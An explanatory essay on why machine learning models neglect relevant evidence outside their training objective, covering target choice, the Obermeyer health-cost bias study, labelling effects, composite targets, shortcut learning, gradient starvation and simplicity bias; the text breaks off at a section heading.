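# Do Machine Learning Models Ignore Relevant Evidence Outside Their Training Objective?

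## What it means for a model to ignore relevant evidence

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The resulting rule is called a model. It takes in information about a case and returns an output, which may be a number, a label or a passage of text. Hospitals, lenders, insurers and courts use models to inform decisions about individual people. Developers usually train a model to do well on one thing they can measure, but the decision often depends on much more. The complaint that models ignore relevant evidence comes mainly from this mismatch, though the complaint covers several different problems.

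Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department with shortness of breath and a sharp pain in her chest. A CT scan shows a nodule in her right lung, a small round spot nine millimetres across. Most such nodules are benign, but a minority are cancers. The scan also shows that her left lung has collapsed. Air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and its pressure is pushing her heart sideways. This is a tension pneumothorax, an emergency that may kill her that day. The hospital runs the scan through a model trained to grade nodules from 0 (looks benign) to 1 (looks malignant), and the model returns 0.12. This grade is accurate, since the nodule is benign, but it gives her doctors no information about the collapsed lung.

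Software much like this is on the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) cleared RevealAI-Lung, which scores a nodule from 0 to 1 after a radiologist has picked it out. The score is based on features of the nodule region, and the developers trained the model on nodules with confirmed diagnoses. The clearance rules out use on anything other than a lung nodule, and use without a practitioner's review. An earlier clearance (FDA, 2023) covers qXR-LN, which marks suspected nodules on chest X-rays. In testing, it found 84.1% of the nodules that expert readers had identified. Failing to mention a collapsed lung would not lower that figure. The older Samsung product used as its benchmark must not be used on patients with lung lesions other than nodules, so somebody has to look at the rest of the lungs before knowing whether the software suits the patient.

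### Input, target and training objective

A model's input is the information it receives about a case. For the nodule model, this is the grid of brightness values that makes up the scan, which doesn't include the woman's pulse or what she told the nurse. A model cannot respond to anything outside its input. *Supervised Learning Foundations*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, builds this limit into its definition of a predictor. Simpler software has the same limit. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes an automated system for deciding who qualifies for a state-provided caregiver. Its form had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee.

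The target is the quantity or label that the model learns to predict. Here it is the eventual diagnosis of the nodule, coded 1 for cancer and 0 for benign. Developers collect old scans for which they know the diagnosis, and they need a number for how wrong each prediction is. That number is the loss. A common choice is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. If a nodule turned out to be cancer and the model gave it 0.3, the loss is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. A prediction of 0.9 would have brought it down to 0.01. The average over a set E of examples is

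mean loss = (1/|E|) × Σ loss(Ŷ(e), Y(e)),

where Ŷ(e) is the prediction for example e and Y(e) is the true value.

Training repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce this number, the loss. In the cycle that Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes for neural networks, the system makes predictions for a batch of examples, compares each one with its label and totals the losses. It then works backwards through the network and adjusts the weights, the internal numbers that determine the output, to reduce the loss. It repeats this process with the next batch. The loss depends only on the model's prediction about the nodule and the nodule's diagnosis. If a collapsed left lung does not help predict whether a spot in the right lung is cancer, weights that make the output respond to the collapse do not reduce the loss, so training does not favour them.

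Language models, the systems that write text, usually go through a further stage of training called reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains this as positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. The feedback can be based on people's preferences or, in subjects such as maths and coding, on whether the answer is correct. Suppose the hospital's model writes a paragraph about each scan, and a grader, either a person or another program, awards it points. These points are called the reward, and training adjusts the model to increase them, just as it earlier adjusted the model to reduce the loss. The "training objective" is the score that training improves, whether a prediction loss or a reward from a grader.

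### Relevance depends on the question

Whether the collapsed lung is relevant evidence depends on the question. Assume that it has no bearing on whether the nodule is cancer, though a real collapse might provide a little information about that. It is still almost the only relevant thing on the scan for deciding what the doctors should do in the next ten minutes.

Lawyers treat relevance the same way. Under Rule 401 of the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2011), evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact more or less probable and "the fact is of consequence in determining the action". The advisory committee adds in its note that relevance is a relation between a piece of evidence and a matter to be proved, not an inherent property of the evidence. The hospital case involves two such matters, the nodule's diagnosis and the woman's treatment, and the model's target covers only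 one of them. So a developer who reports that the model graded this scan correctly and a doctor who complains that it missed something obvious can both be right.

There is a formal version, from John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*. They define a feature as strongly relevant to a label if, in at least one possible case, learning the feature's value changes the probability of the label even when the values of all the other features are already known. Write A for the collapse with all its visible signs, S for everything else on the scan, Y for "the nodule is cancer" and D for "she needs the air drained now". Then

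p(Y | A, S) = p(Y | S), but p(D | A, S) ≠ p(D | S).

The collapse is irrelevant to the target and decisive for the decision.

A groups all the signs together, but some of them may be redundant. A tension pneumothorax shows up as a dark region of air, a shrunken lung and a displaced heart, and once two of these are known, the third may add nothing. John and colleagues call a feature weakly relevant if it is unnecessary while a substitute is available but informative once the substitute is removed. In their example, the label is "yes" when exactly one of two yes-or-no features, X₁ and X₂, is "yes". A further feature, X₄, is always the opposite of X₂. Predicting the label therefore requires X₁ and either X₂ or X₄. Similarly, a model that responds to the air but doesn't use the heart's position may have missed nothing important.

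Rule 401 sets a very low bar, since "any tendency" is enough. A fact that raised the probability of cancer from 12% to 12.1% would qualify, though no doctor would change the treatment because of it. A stricter definition is more useful for judging models: relevant evidence is information that would change a well-informed judgment on the question someone has to decide. The requirement of total evidence, the principle that a sound judgment must rest on all such evidence, is a separate matter.

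### Neglect, and how to test for it

A model ignores a piece of relevant evidence if its output stays the same, or nearly the same, when that evidence changes. This definition describes the model's behaviour and assumes nothing about attention or understanding, so in principle anyone who can run the model can check it.

We can test whether a model ignores a fact by changing that fact and holding the rest fixed. For example, we could edit a copy of the woman's scan so that the left lung is fully expanded and the heart sits in its usual place, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. If the model returns 0.12 for both scans, its output is insensitive to the collapse, even though a doctor would treat the two patients completely differently. Sometimes a developer builds in this insensitivity by hand. Google gives the example of a temperature scale divided into cold, temperate and warm. A model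 that receives only the category treats 13 degrees and 22 degrees identically, because both count as temperate, and training on those categories cannot change that.

Several things can spoil the test. If an edit removes the air but leaves the heart displaced, the resulting chest is unlike those in the training data, and the model's response to it may mean little. An unchanged score could also come from a model that responds to nothing, so it helps to make a second edit that ought to raise the score, such as giving the nodule a spiky edge, and check that it does. Language models' outputs can also vary from one run to the next, so the tester needs many pairs of scans and a threshold, set beforehand, below which a change counts as none.

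The nodule score is also limited as a test output because a number for cancer risk cannot report a collapsed lung. With a model that writes text, a tester can check whether the text mentions it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) used written radiology scenarios that pair a nodule with a second, dangerous finding, such as a tension pneumothorax. It varied the instruction instead of the evidence, giving the same model each case with an open request for all clinically significant findings and with a narrower request about the nodule. Let R be 1 if the output reports the dangerous finding and 0 if it does not. The gap for each case is R(open) − R(narrow), and Shin estimated it only over cases where R(open) = 1. This excludes cases where the model misses the finding even under the open request, since the model may be unable to detect it and the case would not show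 the effect of the instruction.

### Five ways evidence drops out

The collapsed lung can go missing from the output for quite different reasons.

1. Nobody recorded it in the input. Perhaps the software crops the scan to a small cube around the nodule, or the decisive fact is something the woman said to the nurse. A doctor at the bedside has that information and the model does not.

2. It bears on something the target omits. The whole scan goes in, air and all, but the target is the nodule's diagnosis, and the collapse has no bearing on that. A model that ignores it can still have a perfect score.

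3. An easier cue displaced it in training. Suppose the hospital trains another model to detect collapsed lungs, using old scans in which most of the patients already had a drainage tube in the chest. The tube is easier to pick up than the air, so the model comes to rely on the tube, which is a shortcut (a cue that predicts the target in the training data but fails when conditions change), and it passes over the woman, who has no tube yet.

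4. The grader did not score it. A language model writes reports on scans, and the grader awards points for an accurate description of the nodule. A sentence about the left lung earns nothing, and if the grader also favours short reports it loses points.

5. The instruction excluded it. A general-purpose model receives the scan with a request to describe the nodule and nothing else. Its report leaves out the collapse, which the same model would have mentioned if the request had been for all findings.

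In each of these failures, the output doesn't mention the left lung, but the failures need different fixes. Grading nodules more accurately would not help the woman, because her collapsed lung is not part of that target. She would benefit greatly if the model became more accurate at detecting collapsed lungs, as measured on patients without tubes. Rewording the request is easy and may be enough for a general-purpose model, but it cannot restore a part of the scan that the software cropped out. A single product can also have more than one of these problems. For example, after the crop is fixed, the model may still miss the collapse because its target never covered it.

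### Some neglect, systematic neglect, and more neglect than people

The claim that models ignore relevant evidence can mean that they neglect some of it. One well-made pair of scans can show this for the nodule model. It is almost certainly true of models in general, because each has a limited input and a limited target, and it is just as true of paper forms and checklists.

Ignoring evidence can also mean neglecting it systematically, in a direction that is predictable from the objective, the data or the instructions. If a tired radiologist overlooks one collapsed lung in fifty at random, a second reader will probably catch most of the errors. The nodule model leaves out every collapsed lung, and running a second copy would not help. Anyone who knew the model's target could have predicted this. Barocas and colleagues draw a related distinction between two kinds of arbitrary decision, following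 the legal and philosophical work of Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. Some decisions are arbitrary because the decision maker applies the rules inconsistently. Others faithfully follow a rule that has no good reason behind it, like those of a track coach who always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers. Software is good at removing inconsistency, but it will apply the sneaker rule consistently too. To show that neglect is systematic, a researcher should name in advance which facts the model will ignore, and then find that the output is insensitive to those facts and sensitive to others, though the effect need not be large.

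The strongest reading is that models neglect more relevant evidence than people do, which does not follow from either of the other readings. People also decide on limited information, and Barocas and colleagues point out that the usual arguments about how much information a decision maker must gather apply to decisions of any kind, automated or not. Suppose the woman's radiologist spots the collapse at once. That may be because radiologists train on the whole chest, because this one was asked "what is wrong with this patient?", or because the patient was visibly gasping for air. Separating these explanations requires a matched-input comparison, in which people and models judge the same case from the same information. To make the comparison fair, they should also answer the same question. A radiologist who received only the cropped image and a request to grade the nodule could not find the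 collapse either.

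## Considerations the training target leaves out

The nodule model's score does not change with the collapsed lung, because the model's training loss depends only on the nodule's diagnosis. Simple algebra shows that even the best possible model would have this limit.

### What the best possible model learns

Take all the cases that share one input, x. The model cannot tell them apart, so it has to give them all the same output, c. Their true values, Y, differ from case to case and have an average, m. In symbols, m = E[Y | X = x], where E stands for an average and the bar means "among cases where". The error on any one case splits into two parts:

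Y − c = (Y − m) + (m − c).

Squaring both sides gives

(Y − c)² = (Y − m)² + 2(Y − m)(m − c) + (m − c)².

Now average over the cases. In the middle term, m − c is the same for every case, and Y − m averages to zero because m is the average of Y. The middle term disappears, leaving

E[(Y − c)² | X = x] = E[(Y − m)² | X = x] + (m − c)².

The first part is the spread of the true values around their average, and no choice of c affects it. The second part is zero when c = m and positive otherwise. The same argument works for every x, so the model with the lowest expected squared loss is

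f(X) = E[Y | X].

The nodule model's diagnoses are coded 1 for cancer and 0 otherwise, so this average is the proportion of cancers. If 12 in every 100 nodules that look like this one are cancers, the best score is 0.12, with an expected loss of 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. A score of 0.30 would add (0.30 − 0.12)² = 0.0324 to the expected loss.

Suppose the developers add another fact, W, to the input. The best model is now E[Y | X, W]. If W adds nothing about the expected value of Y once X is known, then

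E[Y | X, W] = E[Y | X],

and the best output is the same for every value of W. The decision-maker may also care about some other outcome, Z, and W may change what to expect of it, so that E[Z | X, W] ≠ E[Z | X]. That makes no difference to f, because Z appears nowhere in the loss.

Real models only approximate this ideal. With limited data, a model may give W a little weight by chance. Other losses lead to other summaries of Y, such as the median for absolute error. But if a loss compares the output only with Y, a fact that leaves the whole distribution of Y unchanged still cannot reduce the loss.

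Here is an invented example. A health insurer has extra nursing support to offer and wants to give it to the sickest patients. It trains a model to predict next year's medical cost. Ruth and Carol have identical insurance records (X), but Carol's latest blood sugar reading (W) is dangerously high and Ruth's is normal. The insurer's data show these averages for patients like them:

| | Ruth | Carol |
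|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar | normal | high |
| Routine care next year | $7,000 | $3,000 |
| Emergency care next year | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Total cost (the target) | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Flare-ups of chronic illness | 1 | 3 |

Patients like Carol see their doctors less often and are hospitalized more often, and the lower spending on doctor visits offsets the higher spending on hospital care. The ideal cost model therefore predicts $8,000 for both women. Replacing Carol's reading with a normal one would not change her score, even though her actual reading is the best evidence that she is sicker.

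The outcome would be worse if Carol's routine care came to $2,000. Her total would then be $7,000, and an accurate model would use the blood sugar reading to rank her below Ruth, even though the reading is evidence of illness and Carol is the sicker patient.

### Medical cost in place of medical need

US health systems have used a target like this one on a large scale. Many run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so software selects the candidates. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such software to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial product.

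The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and had access to the software's scores, inputs and training target, which outsiders rarely see. Their sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The software took in the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its target was total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and it referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

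The product's scores corresponded to similar costs for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe illness among Black patients than among White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a selection without this gap, replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

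Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but some patients may still have lacked transport to a clinic or time off work, and the researchers also point to evidence of mistrust and of discrimination by doctors. A model that predicted spending accurately had to reproduce this difference.

To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same records, each with a different target. They tested the models on patients held back from training. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

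| Target | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The insurance records already contained the evidence of illness. Each model did best on its own target, as expected from the algebra. The health model captured about a quarter less of the costs than the cost model, but the Black share of its top group was nearly double.

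Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions and could see information from patients' records, so they could have corrected the scores, but they corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that may be due to chance (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

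This is good evidence of systematic neglect, but it comes from comparing groups. The researchers did not edit individual records to see whether the scores changed. The programme is meant to benefit patients, but the researchers measured patients' needs, not how much they would benefit. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and the study did not test this.

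The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same problem. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost. The measure of bias, the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score, fell 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

It is less clear whether customers ever received that version. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) chose eight tools still in use as case studies. One was Optum's ImpactPro, which they identify as the product in the 2019 study. They list its target as healthcare costs, but they cite the 2019 study for this, so the listing does not show whether Optum had since changed the target.

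*When is automated decision making legitimate?* also raises the less charitable possibility that the health system really did want to cut costs, regardless of whose health improved. The target would then have matched the goal, and the problem would be the goal itself. Saving money was at least part of the aim. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that care management works mainly by preventing medical crises, and that it increases spending on primary care and help at home. So total cost looks like a doubtful target even for a health system that only wanted to save money. Avoidable cost would have been closer to what the programme could reduce.

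### Decisions that serve several goals

Most decisions about people have more than one goal. An omitted outcome is a result that the decision-maker cares about but the target does not include. Suppose a decision's full value is Y + kZ, where Y is the target, Z is the omitted outcome, and k is how much Z matters compared with Y. A perfect model of Y ranks people by E[Y | X], where X is the model's inputs, and ignores Z. The damage depends on how Y and Z are related. If people who score high on one nearly always score high on the other, leaving out Z hardly changes the ranking. But cost and illness are also strongly correlated, and that correlation still broke down predictably for Black patients.

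An omitted outcome is also hard to notice because developers usually test a model by comparing its predictions with the same target they trained it on, so the test omits that outcome too. The reward a grader gives a language model has the same limit.

An obvious way to screen applicants for a sales job is to predict how much each will sell. Wang and colleagues point out that this leaves out whether a person is polite to customers or gets along with coworkers, and that a rude or difficult salesperson can reduce the company's total sales despite having excellent figures. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues faced a similar problem when they compared judges' bail decisions with a model that predicts missed court dates, because judges may also care about violence or racial equity.

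Sometimes the training target combines outcomes that the decision should treat separately. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) describes software that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court appointment. The legally relevant risks at a bail hearing are narrower, such as the defendant leaving the area to escape trial or violently harming someone. Many people miss court because they have no transport or are confused about the date. Training that counts every missed appointment the same does not reward a model for distinguishing these people from those who flee, even if their records would make that possible.

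### Labels that answer a different question

In these examples the target is an event, such as a hospital bill or a missed hearing. Often the target is instead a person's answer to a question, and the wording of the question determines which considerations the target reflects. Suppose a landlord bans aggressive dogs and wants software to check photographs of tenants' pets. The developers could ask people whether each dog looks aggressive and treat every "yes" as a violation, or they could show people the rule and ask whether the dog breaks it. Logically, the two questions should give the same result.

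*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people label items differently when they identify features than when they judge whether a rule has been broken. The researchers wrote rules, each prohibiting three features, for four settings: office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings, and comments in an online forum. They collected 2,000 images or texts for each setting, and 20 people in each of two groups labelled every item. One group saw no rule and ticked the features that were present, and the researchers counted any tick as a violation. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then gave their reasons.

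People who only described the items produced more violations in all four settings. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Ignoring direction, the two sets of labels differed by about 10 points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and dogs. The two groups gave significantly different labels to 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments.

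Balagopalan and colleagues ran a third version to test whether the difference arose only because the people who saw the rule knew more about the situation. Plenty of bare skin, for example, means something different in an office than on a night out. In this version, people described the features after learning what the judgment was for, such as whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". Their labels still differed significantly from the direct judgments.

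The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgments. Models trained on the descriptions were less accurate and wrongly predicted more violations. Their accuracy fell by about as much as it would from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the training data.

The derivation explains why the models were harsher. A model trained on people's answers learns the average answer. Suppose 55% of people tick "aggressive" for a dog, but only 40% say it breaks the rule. With a 50% threshold, a model trained on the ticks will judge that the dog breaks the rule, while a model trained on the judgments will not.

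The descriptions may leave out the harm of a wrong accusation. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who describe a picture treat both kinds of mistake alike, whereas people who judge a violation know they could harm someone and give the benefit of the doubt. The study also used invented rules and drew all its participants from one online labour platform, so the size of the gap may differ for judges or professional moderators. Direct judgments are the right target only if the aim is to reproduce what people decide, and those decisions may carry unwanted prejudices.

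### Predictive optimization and its defenders

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use the term "predictive optimization" for learning a decision rule by predicting a target. They contrast it with the traditional way of making policy, in which people argue about which criteria should count and how much. In predictive optimization, people choose a target, and the data determine the weights.

A traditional college admissions committee considers an applicant's achievements, character and circumstances, often without saying exactly what it is trying to achieve. The alternative is to predict each applicant's college grades and admit those with the highest predictions. The advantages are that a criterion counts only if it helps to predict grades, and that the college can measure how accurate the predictions were. But anything else the college values must be added to the target, or it gets no weight of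 its own. Hardship, for example, counts only as far as it predicts grades, so it may count against the applicant.

Wang and colleagues, including Barocas and Narayanan, apply the term more narrowly, to machine learning that predicts individuals' futures in order to make decisions about them. They examined eight tools and found evidence, some of it partial, of the same seven kinds of flaw in each. One of the seven is a mismatch between the target and what the developer wants to measure. In their 2023 draft, they call such systems "presumptively illegitimate" and put the burden of justification on the developers.

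Defenders of explicit targets ask what the software would replace. Johnson and Zhang (2022), in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, studied waiting lists for US housing vouchers and formulas for school funding. Officials there mostly sort people by hand-made categories. They choose attributes such as age or disability, cut continuous measures like income into bands, and write rules that turn the categories into priorities. These rules also leave out relevant considerations. For example, housing authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents, although helping those households seems closer to the vouchers' basic purpose. The officials may have intended this, but they rarely gave reasons. Rebecca Johnson, in the McCourt School's *How do policymakers decide whom to help?*, adds that points systems often rank homelessness below age and disability, which suggests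 that groups representing elderly and disabled people have more political power. She also credits categories with leaving room for several competing ideas of who deserves help.

Abebe and colleagues make a related argument. A standard such as "the best interests of the child" lets a social worker respond to the particular family, but it also hides choices that nobody has debated. Software needs a definite objective, so somebody has to choose one, and other people can object to the choice. Critics of bail software could say exactly what was wrong with its target because the target was explicit.

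A written training target can be inspected, which is a good reply to anyone who compares software with an ideal committee. It is a weaker reason to expect that someone will add the missing considerations. Obermeyer and colleagues could diagnose the problem because the cost target was explicit and they knew what it was. But they had unusual access to a commercial product, and cost prediction was by then so normal that the Society of Actuaries had used it to measure the accuracy of ten leading tools. A written target also shows only what someone put in, so a critic still has to notice what is missing.

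Hand-made rules can also be improved. In reply to Johnson and Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that officials could test such rules, and that well-designed formulas simple enough to calculate by hand can be about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. Naming the target also doesn't reveal every value in a system. Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that values also enter through choices inside the model's design. The labels study suggests one such value, the weight a system gives to wrongly accusing someone.

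### How far composite targets help

If the target leaves out an outcome, the natural repair is to add it. Let the new target be T = Y + kZ. By the same derivation, the best model is

E[T | X, W] = E[Y | X, W] + k × E[Z | X, W].

A fact that bears only on Z now changes the output. If we measure cost in thousands of dollars and Z is the number of flare-ups, Ruth's score is 8 + k and Carol's is 8 + 3k. Carol comes first for any positive k, so the blood sugar reading again affects the ranking.

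The difficulty is choosing k. A third patient, Dora, has an expected cost of $12,000 and one flare-up, so her score is 12 + k. She ranks above Carol if k is less than 2 and below her if k is more than 2. Their order therefore depends on whether preventing a flare-up is worth more than $2,000 of spending, which can't be settled from any amount of data about the three women. Barocas and colleagues warn that composite targets quickly become unwieldy and that their makers rarely subject them to serious debate. A target with a dozen outcomes would require its makers to defend a dozen such weights. Moon and Guha (2026) therefore shift attention from the model itself to how ranks and weights structure the tools that public agencies use to set priorities.

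A wrong weight can even cause the model to neglect relevant facts in new ways. With k = 2, a fact that lowers a patient's expected cost by $2,000 and raises the expected number of flare-ups by one leaves the score unchanged. This is a fair balance if 2 is the right weight, but if flare-ups matter more than that, the model is ignoring something important, and readers can't detect the error from the scores alone.

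One way around this is to predict cost and health separately and give decision-makers both numbers. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated something similar by choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of predicted cost, which produced the 26.9% figure. Separate predictions show the trade-off and let decision-makers change how they weigh cost against health without retraining a model. They also give decision-makers more work, which reduces the savings that made the software attractive.

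The 84% improvement is the best evidence that composite targets work, and it is large for such a simple change. But the test measured bias in chronic conditions after the developers had added health to the target, so it favored the new target. The result does not show what happened to outcomes that neither target included, such as pain. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of health. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses, so the new target could still reflect some of the barrier to care.

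Some goals cannot be captured by scoring each person separately. A college that wants students with a range of interests cannot judge what an applicant would contribute without knowing who else is coming, and adding another term to each applicant's training target does not provide that information.

A target can also include every outcome that matters and still omit the effect of the decision. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model correctly predicts that two students will drop out. One is failing her courses and might stay if she got extra teaching, while the other is moving to a different city. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, analyses the same problem in a public employment service that assigns jobseekers to training and other programmes by their predicted risk of unemployment. The people at highest risk are not necessarily those a programme would help most,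 so even a perfect predictor of unemployment may not do the most good. Estimating who would benefit means comparing outcomes with and without the programme, which usually takes an experiment or further assumptions. For decisions such as loans, an experiment could take years to produce results.

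## How an easy cue displaces other evidence during training

A model can also neglect evidence that bears directly on its target. The collapsed-lung detector that relies on drainage tubes, for example, ignores the air outside the lung. This neglect comes from how training selects among several pieces of evidence that all predict the target. Adding outcomes to the target would not help, since the target is already the right one.

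### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the standard account of this problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They bring together failures that researchers had reported under separate names, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious signals). They use "shortcut" for the whole decision rule, not only the cue behind it. Standard benchmarks rarely expose shortcuts because developers usually split one collection of data at random into training and test sets, so a cue that predicts the label in one set also predicts it in the other.

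One model detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the model could predict it reasonably well from the hospital, with little information about the patient's lungs.

A text example is BERT, a language model that had to pick the correct line of argument from a set of options. In that dataset, checking for the word "not" was enough to do better than chance. When researchers removed such cues, BERT's performance dropped to chance. In both cases, the model neglected relevant evidence in its input, which was the state of the lungs in the first case and the content of the argument in the second.

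### Two cues that are both always right

A small calculation shows how this can happen even when nothing goes wrong in training. Suppose a model has to predict a label y, either +1 or −1, from two numbers. In the training data the first number is always 4y and the second is always y, so either one is enough to predict every label correctly. The model computes a score by multiplying the first number by a weight a and the second by a weight b, then adding the results. The model predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative.

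This is logistic regression. Its usual loss, the log-loss, is

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)),

where m is y times the score. This quantity is the margin. It is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows as the model becomes more confident. Every training case here has the same margin, m = 4a + b.

Training starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly moves each one a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Differentiating the loss gives the size of each step:

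change in a = 4 × η × g, change in b = η × g, where g = 1/(1 + e^m)

and η is a small constant, the learning rate. The step for a is always four times the step for b, so the weights stay in the ratio 4 to 1. The first cue is also four times as large as the second. Its contribution to the score is 4a = 16b, against b for the second cue, a ratio of 16 to 1.

Suppose the first cue reverses after deployment while the second stays correct. The margin becomes −16b + b = −15b, which is negative for any positive b, so the model is wrong every time. Longer training raises b and makes the model more confident in its wrong answers.

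After 1,000 steps with η = 0.01, a is about 1.20 and b is about 0.30. The model then gives the right label a probability of 99.4% on cases like those in training. If we reverse only the second cue, that probability falls to 98.9%, a change small enough to count as neglect by any reasonable threshold. If we reverse only the first cue, the model gives the *wrong* label a probability of 98.9%.

The loss is close to zero, so the model has met its training objective. John and colleagues would call the second cue weakly relevant, because it adds nothing while the first is available. The factor of 4 represents whatever makes a cue easy to pick up. In this example the developer could divide the first number by 4 to make the two cues count equally, but nobody has a list of all the cues in a chest X-ray to rescale in this way.

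### Gradient starvation

The quantity g appears in both steps. It falls from 0.5 to 0.006 by the thousandth step, almost entirely because of the first cue, and the second cue's steps shrink with it. Once the strong cue has made the loss small, the model learns little more about the weak one. Without the first cue in the data, the same 1,000 steps would have brought b to 2.18 instead of 0.30.

This effect is known as gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a general definition. Let z₂ be the network's response to the second cue at the end of training, and s₁ the strength of the first. The first cue starves the second if

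dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0,

that is, if strengthening the first cue weakens the final response to the second. They proved that this happens under several assumptions: the network is so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights, there are two classes, training uses the log-loss with a penalty on large weights, and two cues of unequal strength overlap in the examples.

They also showed it in an ordinary small network with 500 hidden units, which had to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, leaving a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through, and the network used only the horizontal position. Training for longer, changing the optimiser and adding several standard remedies for overfitting made no difference.

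Geirhos and colleagues mention a similar effect in animals, called the "blocking effect." An animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fails to learn about a second signal that predicts it equally well. In neural networks, gradient starvation, where a dominant cue keeps a network from learning weaker ones, is not always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that it can protect a network from learning chance patterns in the training data if the dominant cue stays reliable.

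### Simple cues can win even when they are worse

In the calculation, a cue was easy because it was large. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studies simplicity instead, defined by the shape of the boundary a model needs. A cue is simple if one straight cut separates the two classes, and more complex if the classes alternate in bands and separating them takes several cuts.

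In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The researchers trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images, then scrambled one half at a time. Scrambling the photographs left the networks' outputs essentially unchanged, while scrambling the digits made them no better than chance. The networks could have used the photographs, since one of the four, GoogLeNet, told cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the photographs alone.

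A second experiment used artificial data in which the simple cue could classify at most 95% of cases correctly, while each of the complex cues could classify all of them. Networks trained without the simple cue reached 100% accuracy on new data. When the researchers put it back, the networks relied on it alone and scored about 94% to 95%. Ignoring the complex cues therefore lowered the networks' accuracy on the task they were trained for, even under the same conditions as training. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not remove the effect. Combining several independently trained networks did not help either, because they all relied on the same simple cue.

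Shah and colleagues also proved a much narrower version of the result, which covers a network with a single hidden layer, trained for a short period on a particular artificial dataset with a different loss (the hinge loss). Their experiments support the broader pattern, but also use data built so that each cue is easy to isolate. Later, in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) noted that the field lacked a general definition of a feature and set out to establish the bias rigorously for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that the bias can harm some groups of people even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples are harder for the model to learn.

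Even a valid cue can displace other evidence. A swan is recognisable from its head, neck or wings, but an image model may depend on just one of these and fail when something hides it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, located the regions that a model depended on, masked them, and trained the model on the masked images as well as the originals. This improved the accuracy of one widely used model by 5.7% on ordinary test images and by 18% on images unlike those in training.

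### The role of the loss

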